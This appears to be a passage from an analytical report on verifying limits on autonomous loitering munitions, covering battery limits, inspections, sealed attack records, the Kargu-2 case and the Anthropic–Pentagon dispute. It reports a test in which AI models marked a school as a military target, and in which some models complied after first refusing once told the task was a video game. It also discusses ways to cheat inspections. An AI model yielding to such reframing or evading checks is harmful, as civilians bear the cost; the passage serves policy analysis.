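A fixed check of coordinates behaves much the same way every time, but some newer systems leave parts of the checking to AI models. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes search-and-rescue drones that use a language model to review plans and flag concerns, such as a flight into prohibited airspace, for a person to approve. In another of the paper's examples, a model gave opposite answers the two times it assessed whether a damaged blue bicycle could belong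 to a missing cyclist on a red one. Flagging concerns is a sensible use for such a model, but a weapon's boundary should not depend on one.

Limits built into hardware are not always permanent. Borghoff and colleagues propose putting rules about timing and authorisation into a reprogrammable chip. They chose it partly for that flexibility, and they regard changing the rules during a mission without losing the guarantees as an unsolved problem. For a weapon, a chip whose settings can be written only once would be less convenient but harder to abuse.

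The two kinds of limit work well together if the physical one sets the maximum and the software can only lower it. The manufacturer of the hypothetical munition could replace the 30-minute battery with a 12-minute one, enough for a single search of the square, and add a firing circuit that also stops working after 12 minutes. A commander near a town could then set the timer to five minutes. If someone deleted that setting, the munition would gain seven minutes, rather than the 25 it would have gained with the original battery.

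## Checking the limits before use

If one army fits 12-minute batteries to its munitions, rival governments will want evidence before they accept the same limit. They could ask for written declarations, open a munition and measure it, watch tests, seal important parts, or examine the software and chips. A determined government could probably cheat on any of these checks, so *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) uses a realistic standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, that inspectors should be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. By that standard, altering a dozen munitions in a stockpile of 10,000 matters much less than altering 5,000.

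### Declarations and data exchange

European governments exchanged data on their weapons for years under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). Members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in 1990 to limit tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. According to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), governments supplied photographs of each type of weapon they owned and, for tanks and heavily armed combat vehicles, the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. An inspector visiting a base could match the vehicles to the photographs and count them. The treaty is now defunct, but the Vienna Document, a related European agreement with similar rules, was still valid when Altmann wrote.

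Altmann suggests a similar exchange, which would also include size, for remotely controlled uncrewed weapons. Checking physical limits would require a few more figures. For the invented loitering munition, a government could declare one warhead, a weight of 10 kg, a top speed of 30 m/s and a battery that stores 60 watt-hours. If the munition draws 300 watts, the battery lasts 12 minutes, enough to fly 21.6 km at top speed in still air. With a 10 m/s tailwind and a 5 km glide, it can reach about 34 km.

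An enemy could use the same figures to park its vehicles 35 km away, or to keep them under cover for 12 minutes after a launch. An army worried about this could declare a maximum of 20 minutes instead. The declaration would still be true, but outsiders would have to assume a longer reach.

A declaration can mislead because the government chooses what to include. The government might leave out a depot, or photograph a munition whose casing would look the same with a bigger battery inside. But a written figure at least gives inspectors something to check, and a false one is hard to explain away.

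Gubrud and Altmann (2013) note in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, even though those bans have no compliance measures. They think a convention on autonomous weapons needs such measures, because some of these weapons could be so useful in war that governments would be tempted to prepare them secretly.

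### Opening the weapon and measuring it

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from the outside, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. An SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 carried one. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, so experts developed a detector that let inspectors tell the missiles apart by their neutron readings without disrupting operations much.

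This inspection was close to ideal because it relied on a physical difference that the owner could not remove without rebuilding the missile, and it revealed little about how the warheads worked.

For the invented munition, the equivalent is to remove the battery and drain it through a known load, which measures the stored energy directly. A lithium battery stores very roughly 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so the declared battery should weigh about 300 grams and a 30-minute one about 750 grams. Weighing the whole munition might expose the extra 450 grams, but the owner could hide them by removing weight elsewhere. Size isn't a reliable guide either, because a newer battery may store more energy in the same space.

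Limits on attacks are often visible from outside. According to Altmann, an inspector can look for bomb bays, machine guns and hard points (the fittings under a wing or fuselage that hold weapons). For example, a drone with hard points for only two missiles can't launch more than two.

Inspectors would have to choose the munitions themselves, at random. If 10% of a large stockpile has oversized batteries, an inspector who opens 30 munitions has a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 1% has them, the chance drops to 26%. Random inspection would therefore probably catch a large violation but miss a small one, which fits Nitze's standard fairly well.

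Opening the casing would also show a rival the sensors, the antennas and the layout of the electronics. The owner could cover everything except the battery compartment and the warhead, but the cover might hide a second battery.

### Watching tests

If inspectors pick a munition from a depot and watch it fly until it comes down, they will measure the effect of every battery in it, including any hidden by the covers. They can also try to trigger the warhead after the time limit, or feed the munition false satellite signals near its boundary.

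Batteries from one production line are much alike, so these tests need far fewer repetitions than tests of a classifier.

Software can behave differently during a test than in use. In 2015, US regulators exposed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A munition could in principle detect the coordinates of a test range and stay within its boundary only there. A limit set by battery life avoids this problem because the battery drains at the same rate wherever it is.

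Test flights reveal a lot about a munition to a rival, including its speed, turning circle and radio frequencies. Boundary trials are the most sensitive, because an observer who sees which false signals fool the munition learns how to attack it. If both sides trusted an independent laboratory, it could run the trials and publish only whether the munition passed.

Outsiders may also learn something from tests they were not invited to observe. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials in autonomous mode, and that a government would struggle to hide such a large programme. This argument is probably weaker now than it was in 2013, because engineers can do much of the work in simulators and armies at war can try new software in combat.

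### Sealing the parts that matter

Inspectors cannot be at every depot all the time, so they need a way to tell whether anyone has changed a weapon since their last visit. Gubrud and Altmann list tamper-proof tags and monitoring devices among the tools that treaty organisations use. A simple tag for the munition would be a blob of clear resin and glitter covering the screws of the battery compartment. The inspector photographs the glitter's random pattern, which is very hard to copy, and checks the tag against the photograph on the next visit.

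A seal reveals almost nothing to a rival, which should appeal to a secretive army. But it shows only that nobody has opened that compartment. A technician could leave the seal intact and wire a second battery to the motor from outside the compartment. Seals also break by accident when soldiers drop crates. And because batteries age, inspectors would have to return every few years to watch the replacement and reseal the compartment.

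It is probably better to seal the firing circuit than the flight battery. A manufacturer could cast the circuit, its self-draining battery and its timer into one block of resin next to the warhead. Anyone extending the limit would then have to replace the block, which is slow and dangerous work on live explosives.

### Software and chips

Governments are least willing to show their software. Mittelsteadt, who wrote the brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes showing inspectors only a small part of it. A weapon has subsystems for navigation, communications, targeting, firing and so on. Most would be secret "quarantine zones", which inspectors must assume contain AI. The firing subsystem would be a "verification zone", where inspectors may examine the code and wiring.

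Inspectors would then trace where the firing subsystem gets its instructions. If an order to fire can come from a quarantine zone, they have to assume that an AI can give it. They can rule this out if every order has to come from a human operator along a path the inspectors can see. Designers could separate the zones by not wiring them together, or by sending every instruction through a checkpoint, a short program that rejects orders from unauthorised sources. One kind of checkpoint would let an AI supply target coordinates but not the order to fire.

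Mittelsteadt's checkpoint is meant to prove that a human makes the decision, so an autonomous weapon would fail it by definition. But engineers could adapt the checkpoint to enforce physical limits. The secret classifier could request an attack, and the checkpoint would pass the request on only if the time, position and number of earlier attacks were within the declared limits. An inspector would have to read a short program instead of a neural network. The inspection would not reveal to a rival how the weapon recognises tanks, but it also would not show how often the weapon mistakes buses for tanks.

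Inspectors who can't see any code could look for AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Mittelsteadt calls this method blunt and suggests it as a first pass. Ordinary processors can also run AI, especially in small drones, so a weapon without an AI chip may still be autonomous. Finding an AI chip doesn't show what the weapon uses it for. The Nvidia computer in the drone from Zaporizhzhia could have been there for navigation, target recognition or both.

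An inspector can detect later changes to the code by recording a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a formula calculates from the whole program. In Mittelsteadt's example, one common formula turns the Book of Genesis, nearly 40,000 words long, into 64 characters. Changing a single letter would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The inspector can therefore keep the hash without learning any secrets, then calculate it again a year later and compare the two.

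A matching hash shows that the code is unchanged, but not that it works well. The match is convincing only if the inspector's own equipment reads the code, because altered software could report the old hash. Routine updates also change the hash, so an army that retrains its classifier every month would produce a mismatch every month. Hashing only the checkpoint would avoid most of these false alarms.

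Two of Mittelsteadt's other proposals look weaker. Obfuscation scrambles a program so that inspectors can hold a working copy without understanding it, but the brief cites an estimate from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that the best methods took about a day to crack. The other proposal is a sensor that picks up the faint radio emissions of a running computer and reports when the pattern changes. In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers also change the emissions. A loitering munition is also switched off in storage for nearly its whole life, so the sensor would suit a ship's gun better.

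Mittelsteadt admits that engineers can't easily divide existing weapons into zones and that opening part of a system to inspectors creates a security risk. His proposals are mainly for weapons that nobody has designed yet.

Research on checking AI in data centres is more detailed but doesn't transfer well to weapons. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but a munition may carry only one chip. They expect that cheats could get around the chip-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other layers, which are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying, would work about as well for weapons. For example, fitting larger batteries to 10,000 munitions would take many technicians, and one of them might report it.

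### Identical drones with and without a human in control

The main objection to checking limits before use is that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one can be physically identical. Suppose a drone has a camera, a computer, a radio link and a missile, and its operator watches the video and presses a button to fire. If the computer can already track and rank targets, Gubrud and Altmann write, making the drone fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a switch in the software. Altmann adds that even if inspectors read the whole program and found no autonomous mode, the army could upload a different version soon after they left.

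The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" (quoted in Altmann) and recommended research into ways of verifying it. Fujimoto and Benz explain that the INF method doesn't help because neutron readings are physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm, and nobody has an equivalent for the behaviour of an AI system.

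This objection seems right when applied to a ban on autonomy. Altmann supports a ban but still thinks confirming compliance in advance is virtually impossible, so he wants investigators to check records after attacks instead.

The difficulty of telling autonomous munitions from remotely controlled ones is a weaker objection to a limit on flight time, because the inspector doesn't have to tell them apart. A munition with a 12-minute battery comes down after about 12 minutes whether a person or a program chooses its target. However, the limit also restricts the remotely controlled version, so armies would lose some performance in weapons that few governments want to ban.

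### What batteries and warheads can rescue

No published trial seems to have tested whether physical limits really answer the objection. The table applies engineering reasoning to the invented munition.

| Limit | Can inspectors check it in advance? | Does it survive a software update? | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time set by the battery | Yes, by draining samples | Yes | Larger batteries; landing and waiting |
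| One attack per munition | Yes, by counting warheads | Yes | The army can launch many at once |
| Size of the explosion | Yes, by setting off samples | Yes | Crowds near the target |
| Timer or counter in a sealed circuit | Mostly, with tests and seals | Yes, if software cannot change the circuit | Wiring that bypasses it |
| Timer or counter in ordinary software | Only on the day | No | A new version can remove it |
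| Containment area | Only on the day | No | False position signals |
| Number launched together | No, but the size of the stockpile is an upper bound | Yes, as far as the stockpile limits it | Undeclared depots |
| Type of target | Only roughly, in trials | No | Unfamiliar scenes |

Owners can change hardware after an inspection too, but it takes longer. If one technician needs half an hour to replace a battery, converting 10,000 munitions takes 5,000 hours of work, or five weeks for a team of 25. After two weeks, 40% of the stockpile would have larger batteries, and an inspector who opened ten munitions at random would be almost certain to find one. Inspections would therefore meet Nitze's standard if they were frequent and at short notice, but not if they were annual. A casing with no room for a larger battery would make the conversion much slower.

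This reply works best for small weapons that destroy themselves. A gun on a warship draws power from the ship and may have thousands of rounds, so neither power nor ammunition sets a useful limit. A drone that returns to base can recharge and fly again, so the limit applies to each flight, not the whole campaign.

Even for the small munition, the reply doesn't work for the containment area, which depends on software and a position signal. The battery only keeps the munition within about 34 km, which may not protect a nearby town.

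### Legal reviews that outsiders can't read

Legal review is another check before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Reviewers can see classified test results that no foreign inspector will get, so a careful review may be the best-informed check. But the reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon, and the protocol doesn't require it to publish their conclusions, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a review was rigorous.

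Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a review that described the conditions in which a classifier fails would help the enemy. A government could still publish the physical assumptions behind the review, for example that the lawyers approved a munition with one warhead and no more than 12 minutes of flight. Inspectors could then check whether the munitions in the depot match the one the lawyers approved.

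Updates weaken legal reviews as well. If an army replaces the classifier a month after the review, the lawyers' conclusion may no longer hold. France pointed out this gap in September 2026.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies can try to limit how armies use their products by writing restrictions into contracts. The best-known case concerns Anthropic's AI model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense always barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

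In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused, and President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage by adversaries.

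Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict. On 27 August the district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the difference. The appeals judges did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without malice, but held that this law doesn't require it, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

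The department worried about reliability during a war. The majority accepted that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. The judges also relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

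For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the rest of the government can still use Anthropic's products. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court for a new hearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

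### Who could check a supplier's terms

Anthropic could not check whether the department obeyed its terms. The district court called those terms "a purely contractual limit". The company can't see what the military asks Claude, and it can't change or switch off a model after delivery. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. The department and its cloud providers test every new model before approving it, which shows how the model behaves but not how soldiers use it later.

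An auditor with access to the requests and the risk scores could do much better, but the department would have to grant that access. Other governments are in a worse position, since the contract contains no promises to them and they may not be able to read it. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with AI companies, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

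OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that the Department of War respects its limits because its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer, and because it runs its own monitoring software, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War*. In July, the company said that its contracts do not allow the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.

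The cloud rule is the most useful part, because a munition that loses its radio link would also lose the model. But someone could still send a drone's video to the cloud and get target coordinates back, and OpenAI would have to detect this through its monitoring. OpenAI is also a paid supplier, so it isn't an outside party. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who isn't neutral either, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo, according to a press report that the district court describes.

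A supplier that could enforce its terms would also worry its customer more. The department justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, and the district court rejected this because the company had no way to do it. If Anthropic had kept an off switch, it could have enforced its terms, but the department would have had a much better case for calling it a risk. A small battery doesn't create this problem, because the manufacturer can't control it remotely.

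Outsiders can test the models that companies sell to the public. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that in November 2026 the evaluation firm Vals AI showed models computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to plain requests. In real satellite photographs of Minab, Iran, it marked a school next to a military compound as a target 69% of the time, while OpenAI's three models never did. Some models refused at first but complied when the testers said the exercise was a video game. No automated filter blocked any response.

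A month earlier, Anthropic had announced rules against using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software. The company called the results "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards. The tests covered public products, so they don't show how the military versions behave or what anyone uses them for. The tests also included Chinese models with few such restrictions, and Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors.

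## Checking the limits after use

Inspectors who measure a munition's battery in a depot learn how far the munition could fly, but somebody has to examine the attack afterwards to learn where soldiers sent it. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann proposed that armies allow this by keeping sealed records of their attacks and showing them to a treaty body later.

A ban on autonomous weapons is hard to verify because a remotely controlled drone may need only new software to become autonomous. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) proposes that governments prove a person commanded each attack, instead of proving that their weapons were incapable of autonomous attacks.

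### A sealed record of every attack

The scheme relies on cryptographic hashes, which inspectors could also use to detect changes in a weapon's software. Soon after an attack, the treaty body gets only a hash of the army's recording. If anyone later edits the recording, it will no longer match the hash, so the army commits itself to one version of events before it reveals any of the recording.

The steps below combine the 2013 paper with the version Altmann published in 2024.

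1. The control station records the video and other data that the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. The recording runs from just before the operator selects a target until shortly after the order to attack. It goes into a "black box", which the army keeps.
2. A "glass box" on the console stores a hash of the recording and the time of the order. The design of its hardware and software is public, so other governments can check what it does.
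3. The weapon has its own black box and glass box. When it fires, the black box records the event, and the glass box stores the time and a hash of the weapon's data.
4. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its hash and time to the weapon, whose glass box stores them too.
5. Inspectors from the treaty body visit periodically, check that the glass boxes work, and copy the hashes and times. They could also download them from a national server over a secure link.
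6. Months later, the treaty body picks an attack, either at random or because something about it looked suspicious. It asks for the original recordings, calculates their hashes and compares them with its copies.

The two times matter as much as the hashes. If the operator gives the order at 14:03:10 and the drone launches its missile at 14:03:12, the order came first and could have caused the launch. If the drone had attacked on its own and somebody had pressed the button afterwards to cover it up, the console's time would be later than the weapon's. The clocks must agree closely for this check to work. If the drone's clock were three seconds behind, it would record the launch at 14:03:09, and a properly commanded attack would look autonomous.

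To operate the weapon, the operator and commander would need physical keys containing their identity codes. Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving which person gave a command is still difficult, and an operator could presumably lend someone a key.

Altmann doesn't expect the technology to be a big hurdle. Armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks, the hashing software is widely used, and the extra cost would be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. But he wrote that the glass boxes still needed development and testing, and that researchers had to systematically study possible ways of cheating.

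### Munitions that destroy themselves

A loitering munition destroys its black box when it explodes. In Altmann's variant for these weapons, the munition sends its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station stores the data and calculates both hashes. He gives few details and says the rules for them still have to be devised.

This variant is weaker because both records are stored in the same place, where one dishonest officer could alter them together before the station calculates the hashes. It also needs a working radio link, which is a minor problem for a remotely controlled munition because it needs the link to receive orders anyway. But an autonomous munition can attack while an enemy is jamming the signal, and the station will then have a record of the launch but not of the attack.

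### What a matching hash can prove

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the recording since the glass box sealed it, but the recording could still have been false from the start. For example, an army could feed the console a fake video of an operator's hands. That would have been hard to do convincingly in 2013, but AI video generators have probably made it much easier.

Even a genuine recording proves only that a person commanded the attack, not that the person identified the target correctly. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 made the decision to fire, so a complete record of that attack would have passed the test. The record would still have helped investigators, because it would have included what the crew saw on the screen and how long they had to think about it.

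The scheme also can't prove that the army recorded every attack, because a drone without a glass box leaves no hash to check. Gubrud and Altmann want governments to register all their remotely operated weapons with the treaty body, but a government that planned to cheat would leave some off the list.

### Recording time, place and number

An autonomous weapon would fail the original test because, by definition, no person commands its individual attacks. The same boxes could still check whether a lawful autonomous weapon stayed within its physical limits. The scheme already stores the time of each attack, and Gubrud mentions that records could also be tied to places. Nobody seems to have published a full design for this, so the version here is only an illustration.

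The main addition would be a record that the army seals before launch. The commander would enter the permitted area, the time limit and the maximum number of attacks, and a glass box would store a hash of the record. If a munition hit a village outside the area, the army couldn't redraw the boundary afterwards to include it.

| Field | When the box records it | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
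| Serial number and hash of the software | Before launch | Which weapon and software version the army used |
| Permitted area, time limit and number of attacks | Before launch | The limits that applied |
| Commander's identity code | Before launch | Who approved those limits |
| Time of activation | At activation | When the time limit began |
| Time of each attack | At each attack | Whether the weapon attacked after its limit |
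| Position, how the weapon calculated it, and the likely error | At each attack | Whether the weapon was inside the area |
| Number of attacks so far and rounds left | At each attack | Whether the weapon exceeded its cap |
| Time of disarming, landing or self-destruction | At the end | Whether the weapon stopped when it should have |

None of these fields contains a picture of the target or the classifier's output. An investigator would need both to judge whether the weapon had identified its target correctly, but a rival could also use them to learn how the weapon recognises targets. A rival could learn much less from records of time, place and number.

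Position is the least reliable field in a munition's record. If false satellite signals lead the munition into a town, the record may still place it inside the permitted square. An investigator would have to compare the recorded position with the location of the crater.

Short records also need protection from guessing. A record containing only a position, to the nearest 10 metres within the 2 km square, and a time, to the nearest second within a 12-minute flight, has about 29 million possible values. Anyone who stole the hash could try them all on a graphics card in under a second and find the match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

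American law could soon require some of these records. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) in June. The bill would make the Pentagon keep records of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions for autonomous weapons that use AI, in enough detail for a review after each attack. It would also require these weapons to complete their attacks within a designated time and area, though it doesn't explicitly list time and position among the records. The bill provides for audits by Pentagon staff with security clearance and gives outside parties no access.

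### Wreckage, video and witnesses

When an army keeps no records or refuses to share them, investigators must rely on what the attack left behind. Kallenborn (2025) argues in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that arms control for autonomous weapons should concentrate on this kind of evidence. Nuclear weapons require special materials and equipment that inspectors can look for, but a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming, and hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. The essay draws on *Sherlock Drone*, a journal article he wrote with Marcel Plichta.

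Kallenborn notes that Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones and lose them in huge numbers, so investigators have plenty of wreckage to study. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video. Investigators can also trace its components, as the organisation Conflict Armament Research does.

Some of a drone's parts can indicate whether it operated autonomously. Kallenborn considers the lack of any means of receiving commands strong evidence that it did. Investigators would have to check for a fibre-optic cable as well as a radio, because operators in Ukraine steer some drones by cable. He also considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence against autonomy. This seems less convincing, since older autonomous weapons such as the Harpy do not need one.

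A drone's behaviour can also suggest whether a human is controlling it. If it reacts faster than a person could, or if hundreds of drones adapt to events together, it is unlikely that a human is controlling each drone. Altmann lists similar warning signs, such as a swarm that splits into more groups than any plausible number of operators could handle. But Kallenborn points out that drones flying along pre-programmed GPS routes can look coordinated without choosing any targets.

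Forensics may not settle every case, because military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and investigators have fewer reference files for them than for commercial models. He suggests combining the wreckage with intercepted orders, public policies and evidence of how the army trains its soldiers. He expects the threat of exposure and sanctions to deter some violations, particularly the most egregious.

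This evidence is often better at showing whether a weapon kept to its physical limits than whether it was autonomous. Anyone with a phone can measure a crater's location. Security cameras and phone videos may record the time of the explosion. Residents may remember how long they heard a munition circling. If several of them independently say 40 minutes and the army had declared a limit of 12 minutes, either the munition exceeded its limit or there was more than one munition.

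Wreckage is much more useful when a launch record exists. If a metal part with a serial number survives the explosion, investigators can ask for the munition's record and compare its launch time and permitted area with the time and place of the strike. This could work even if jamming stopped the munition from sending data. A serial number with no matching record would be evidence that the army had left an attack out of its records.

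### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known attempt to determine from outside whether a weapon acted autonomously concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. On 27 March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government announced an offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) later reported that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

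The panel's wording doesn't establish that robots had hunted people on their own for the first time, although news outlets soon suggested it. The word "or" leaves open which kind of weapon carried out any particular strike. A weapon programmed to work without a link may still have had one, as The Verge points out in an article reprinted in Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The panel's account of the offensive gives no time, place or number of deaths for any individual Kargu-2 strike. Its list of embargo violations gives 27 May, two months after the offensive began, as the date when Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya was discovered.

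Experts disagreed about the passage. Kallenborn told The Verge that it "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He noted that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which made it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Turkey's defence industry chief, Ismail Demir, denied it too, although he said Turkey had the technology to field drones that could. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he says that humans control even the navigation to the target. But anonymous sources told Al-Monitor (2021) that the drones had flown to the target areas autonomously, and that operators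 had then decided on the strikes.

STM's descriptions don't settle the matter. The Verge quotes the company advertising machine learning that lets the drone respond to targets such as vehicles and people. But STM says on its current product page, *KARGU*, that the operator fully performs the strike. Both could be true, because a drone may recognise a person on video and still wait for an order. According to Kallenborn, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

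Investigators could more easily identify the weapon used in another attack in the same war. On 4 January 2020, an explosion killed about 30 people at Tripoli's military academy. A technical team from the Libyan defence ministry collected fragments at the site the next day. It identified the weapon from the fragments as a Blue Arrow 7, a Chinese-made laser-guided missile, and concluded that a drone had fired it. Fragments of a Kargu-2's casing, however, would not show whether a person had triggered its attack.

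Sealed records might have resolved the dispute. If operators had commanded the strikes, whoever controlled the drones could have produced recordings that matched hashes from 2020. Altmann suggests that governments could start keeping such records voluntarily, before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. A falsely accused government could then offer its records as evidence.

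### What civilian investigators can demand

When the NTSB investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, the car's computer records had survived and US law allowed it to subpoena evidence and witnesses, so it did not have to rely on wreckage and anonymous sources. It could ask a court to enforce its subpoenas, and it is independent of both the carmakers and the road safety regulator. The investigators still needed Uber to explain some of the software's behaviour.

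Civilian companies sometimes hide evidence as well. Cruise, which operated the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The authorities could punish Cruise because they had legal power over it and could obtain the video.

No outside body has comparable power over an army. Even the NTSB's authority over aircraft accidents generally excludes those that involve only military aircraft. The British and American armed forces ran their own inquiries after the Tornado shootdown, and the GGE on LAWS likewise left investigations to each state in its December 2025 draft. Gubrud and Altmann's treaty body could ask for a recording, but it couldn't send police to collect one. Altmann expects governments to cooperate because they will want to demonstrate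 their compliance. This seems likely when the recording clears them, but much less so otherwise. A treaty could help by treating an unexplained refusal as a violation, so that a government would gain nothing by hiding a recording.

### Secrecy, missing records and delay

Armies will worry that records of their attacks could help an enemy. Gubrud and Altmann reply that the treaty body would hold only hashes, which are useless to a thief, and each army would keep its own recordings until they no longer mattered to the fighting. They reject live monitoring of the battlefield as too intrusive.

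This reply works better for the hashes than for the recordings, because a year-old video can still reveal how good a drone's camera is and how its operators work. Gubrud and Altmann say that a government could reveal selected details, but a single hash of the whole recording can't verify one part on its own. Designers could instead hash each field separately. The army could then release the time and position of an attack, and the treaty body could check them without seeing the video. For physical limits, that would answer most of the objection.

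Missing records are a harder problem. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), a paper on the control of AI software agents, warns that every record in a set can pass its own check while the set is incomplete. Its developers had to fix this flaw in their own system. The usual remedy is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before, so removing a record from the middle breaks the chain.

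An insider with access to both the database and the signing keys could still rebuild the whole chain. As the paper notes, anyone who held an earlier copy would be able to tell. The treaty body's regular downloads would provide such copies, which is a good reason to make them frequent. Inspectors could also count the weapons. If a government had registered 1,000 munitions and 700 remained, its records should account for the other 300. But the government could claim that some of the missing munitions were destroyed in an enemy strike on a depot, and in a war this would often be true. Neither method would detect an attack by a munition that the government had never registered.

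Protecting secrets delays the checks. Altmann expects the treaty body to wait for months, though probably not much longer than a year. Some wars last far longer, and an army could argue that its recordings remain sensitive until the fighting ends. Gubrud believes the prospect of later exposure would be enough to deter governments from using fully autonomous weapons. It may deter a government that depends on allies or cares about its reputation, but one that fears losing the war will probably put off worrying about exposure.

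A late check also does little to stop a fault from recurring. If a treaty body took a year to discover that a munition kept leaving its permitted area, the army might already have launched thousands more. The army's own investigators could read the same records on the day of the attack, so the army has a reason to keep them even if no outsider asks to see them.

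## Which demands the physical limits meet

The hypothetical loitering munition now has a battery that lasts 12 minutes, a firing circuit that goes dead after the same 12 minutes, one warhead, and software that should keep it inside a 2 km square. The table compares it with what governments, the Red Cross and campaigners ask for. The verdicts are judgements about an invented weapon.

| Demand | Does the munition meet it? | What the answer depends on |
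|---|---|---|
| Limited duration | Yes | The battery and the firing circuit |
| Limited area | Partly | The battery confines it only to within about 34 km; the square depends on a true position signal |
| Limited number of attacks | Yes, for each munition | How many munitions the army launches |
| A way to become harmless | Yes | The draining battery, though the explosive remains |
| No civilians present | Not by itself | Surveillance before launch, and nobody arriving afterwards |
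| Military objectives by nature only | On paper | What actually triggers the classifier |
| No targeting of people | Probably | The trigger, and later software updates |
| Predictable effects | Partly | The limits cap the harm but don't determine which vehicle the munition hits |
| Human judgement and control | No | The commander |

### Time, area and number

No draft or Red Cross proposal sets a maximum time or area, so almost any figure would satisfy the wording. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate pointed this out at the expert group's final session to show that the measures were already general.

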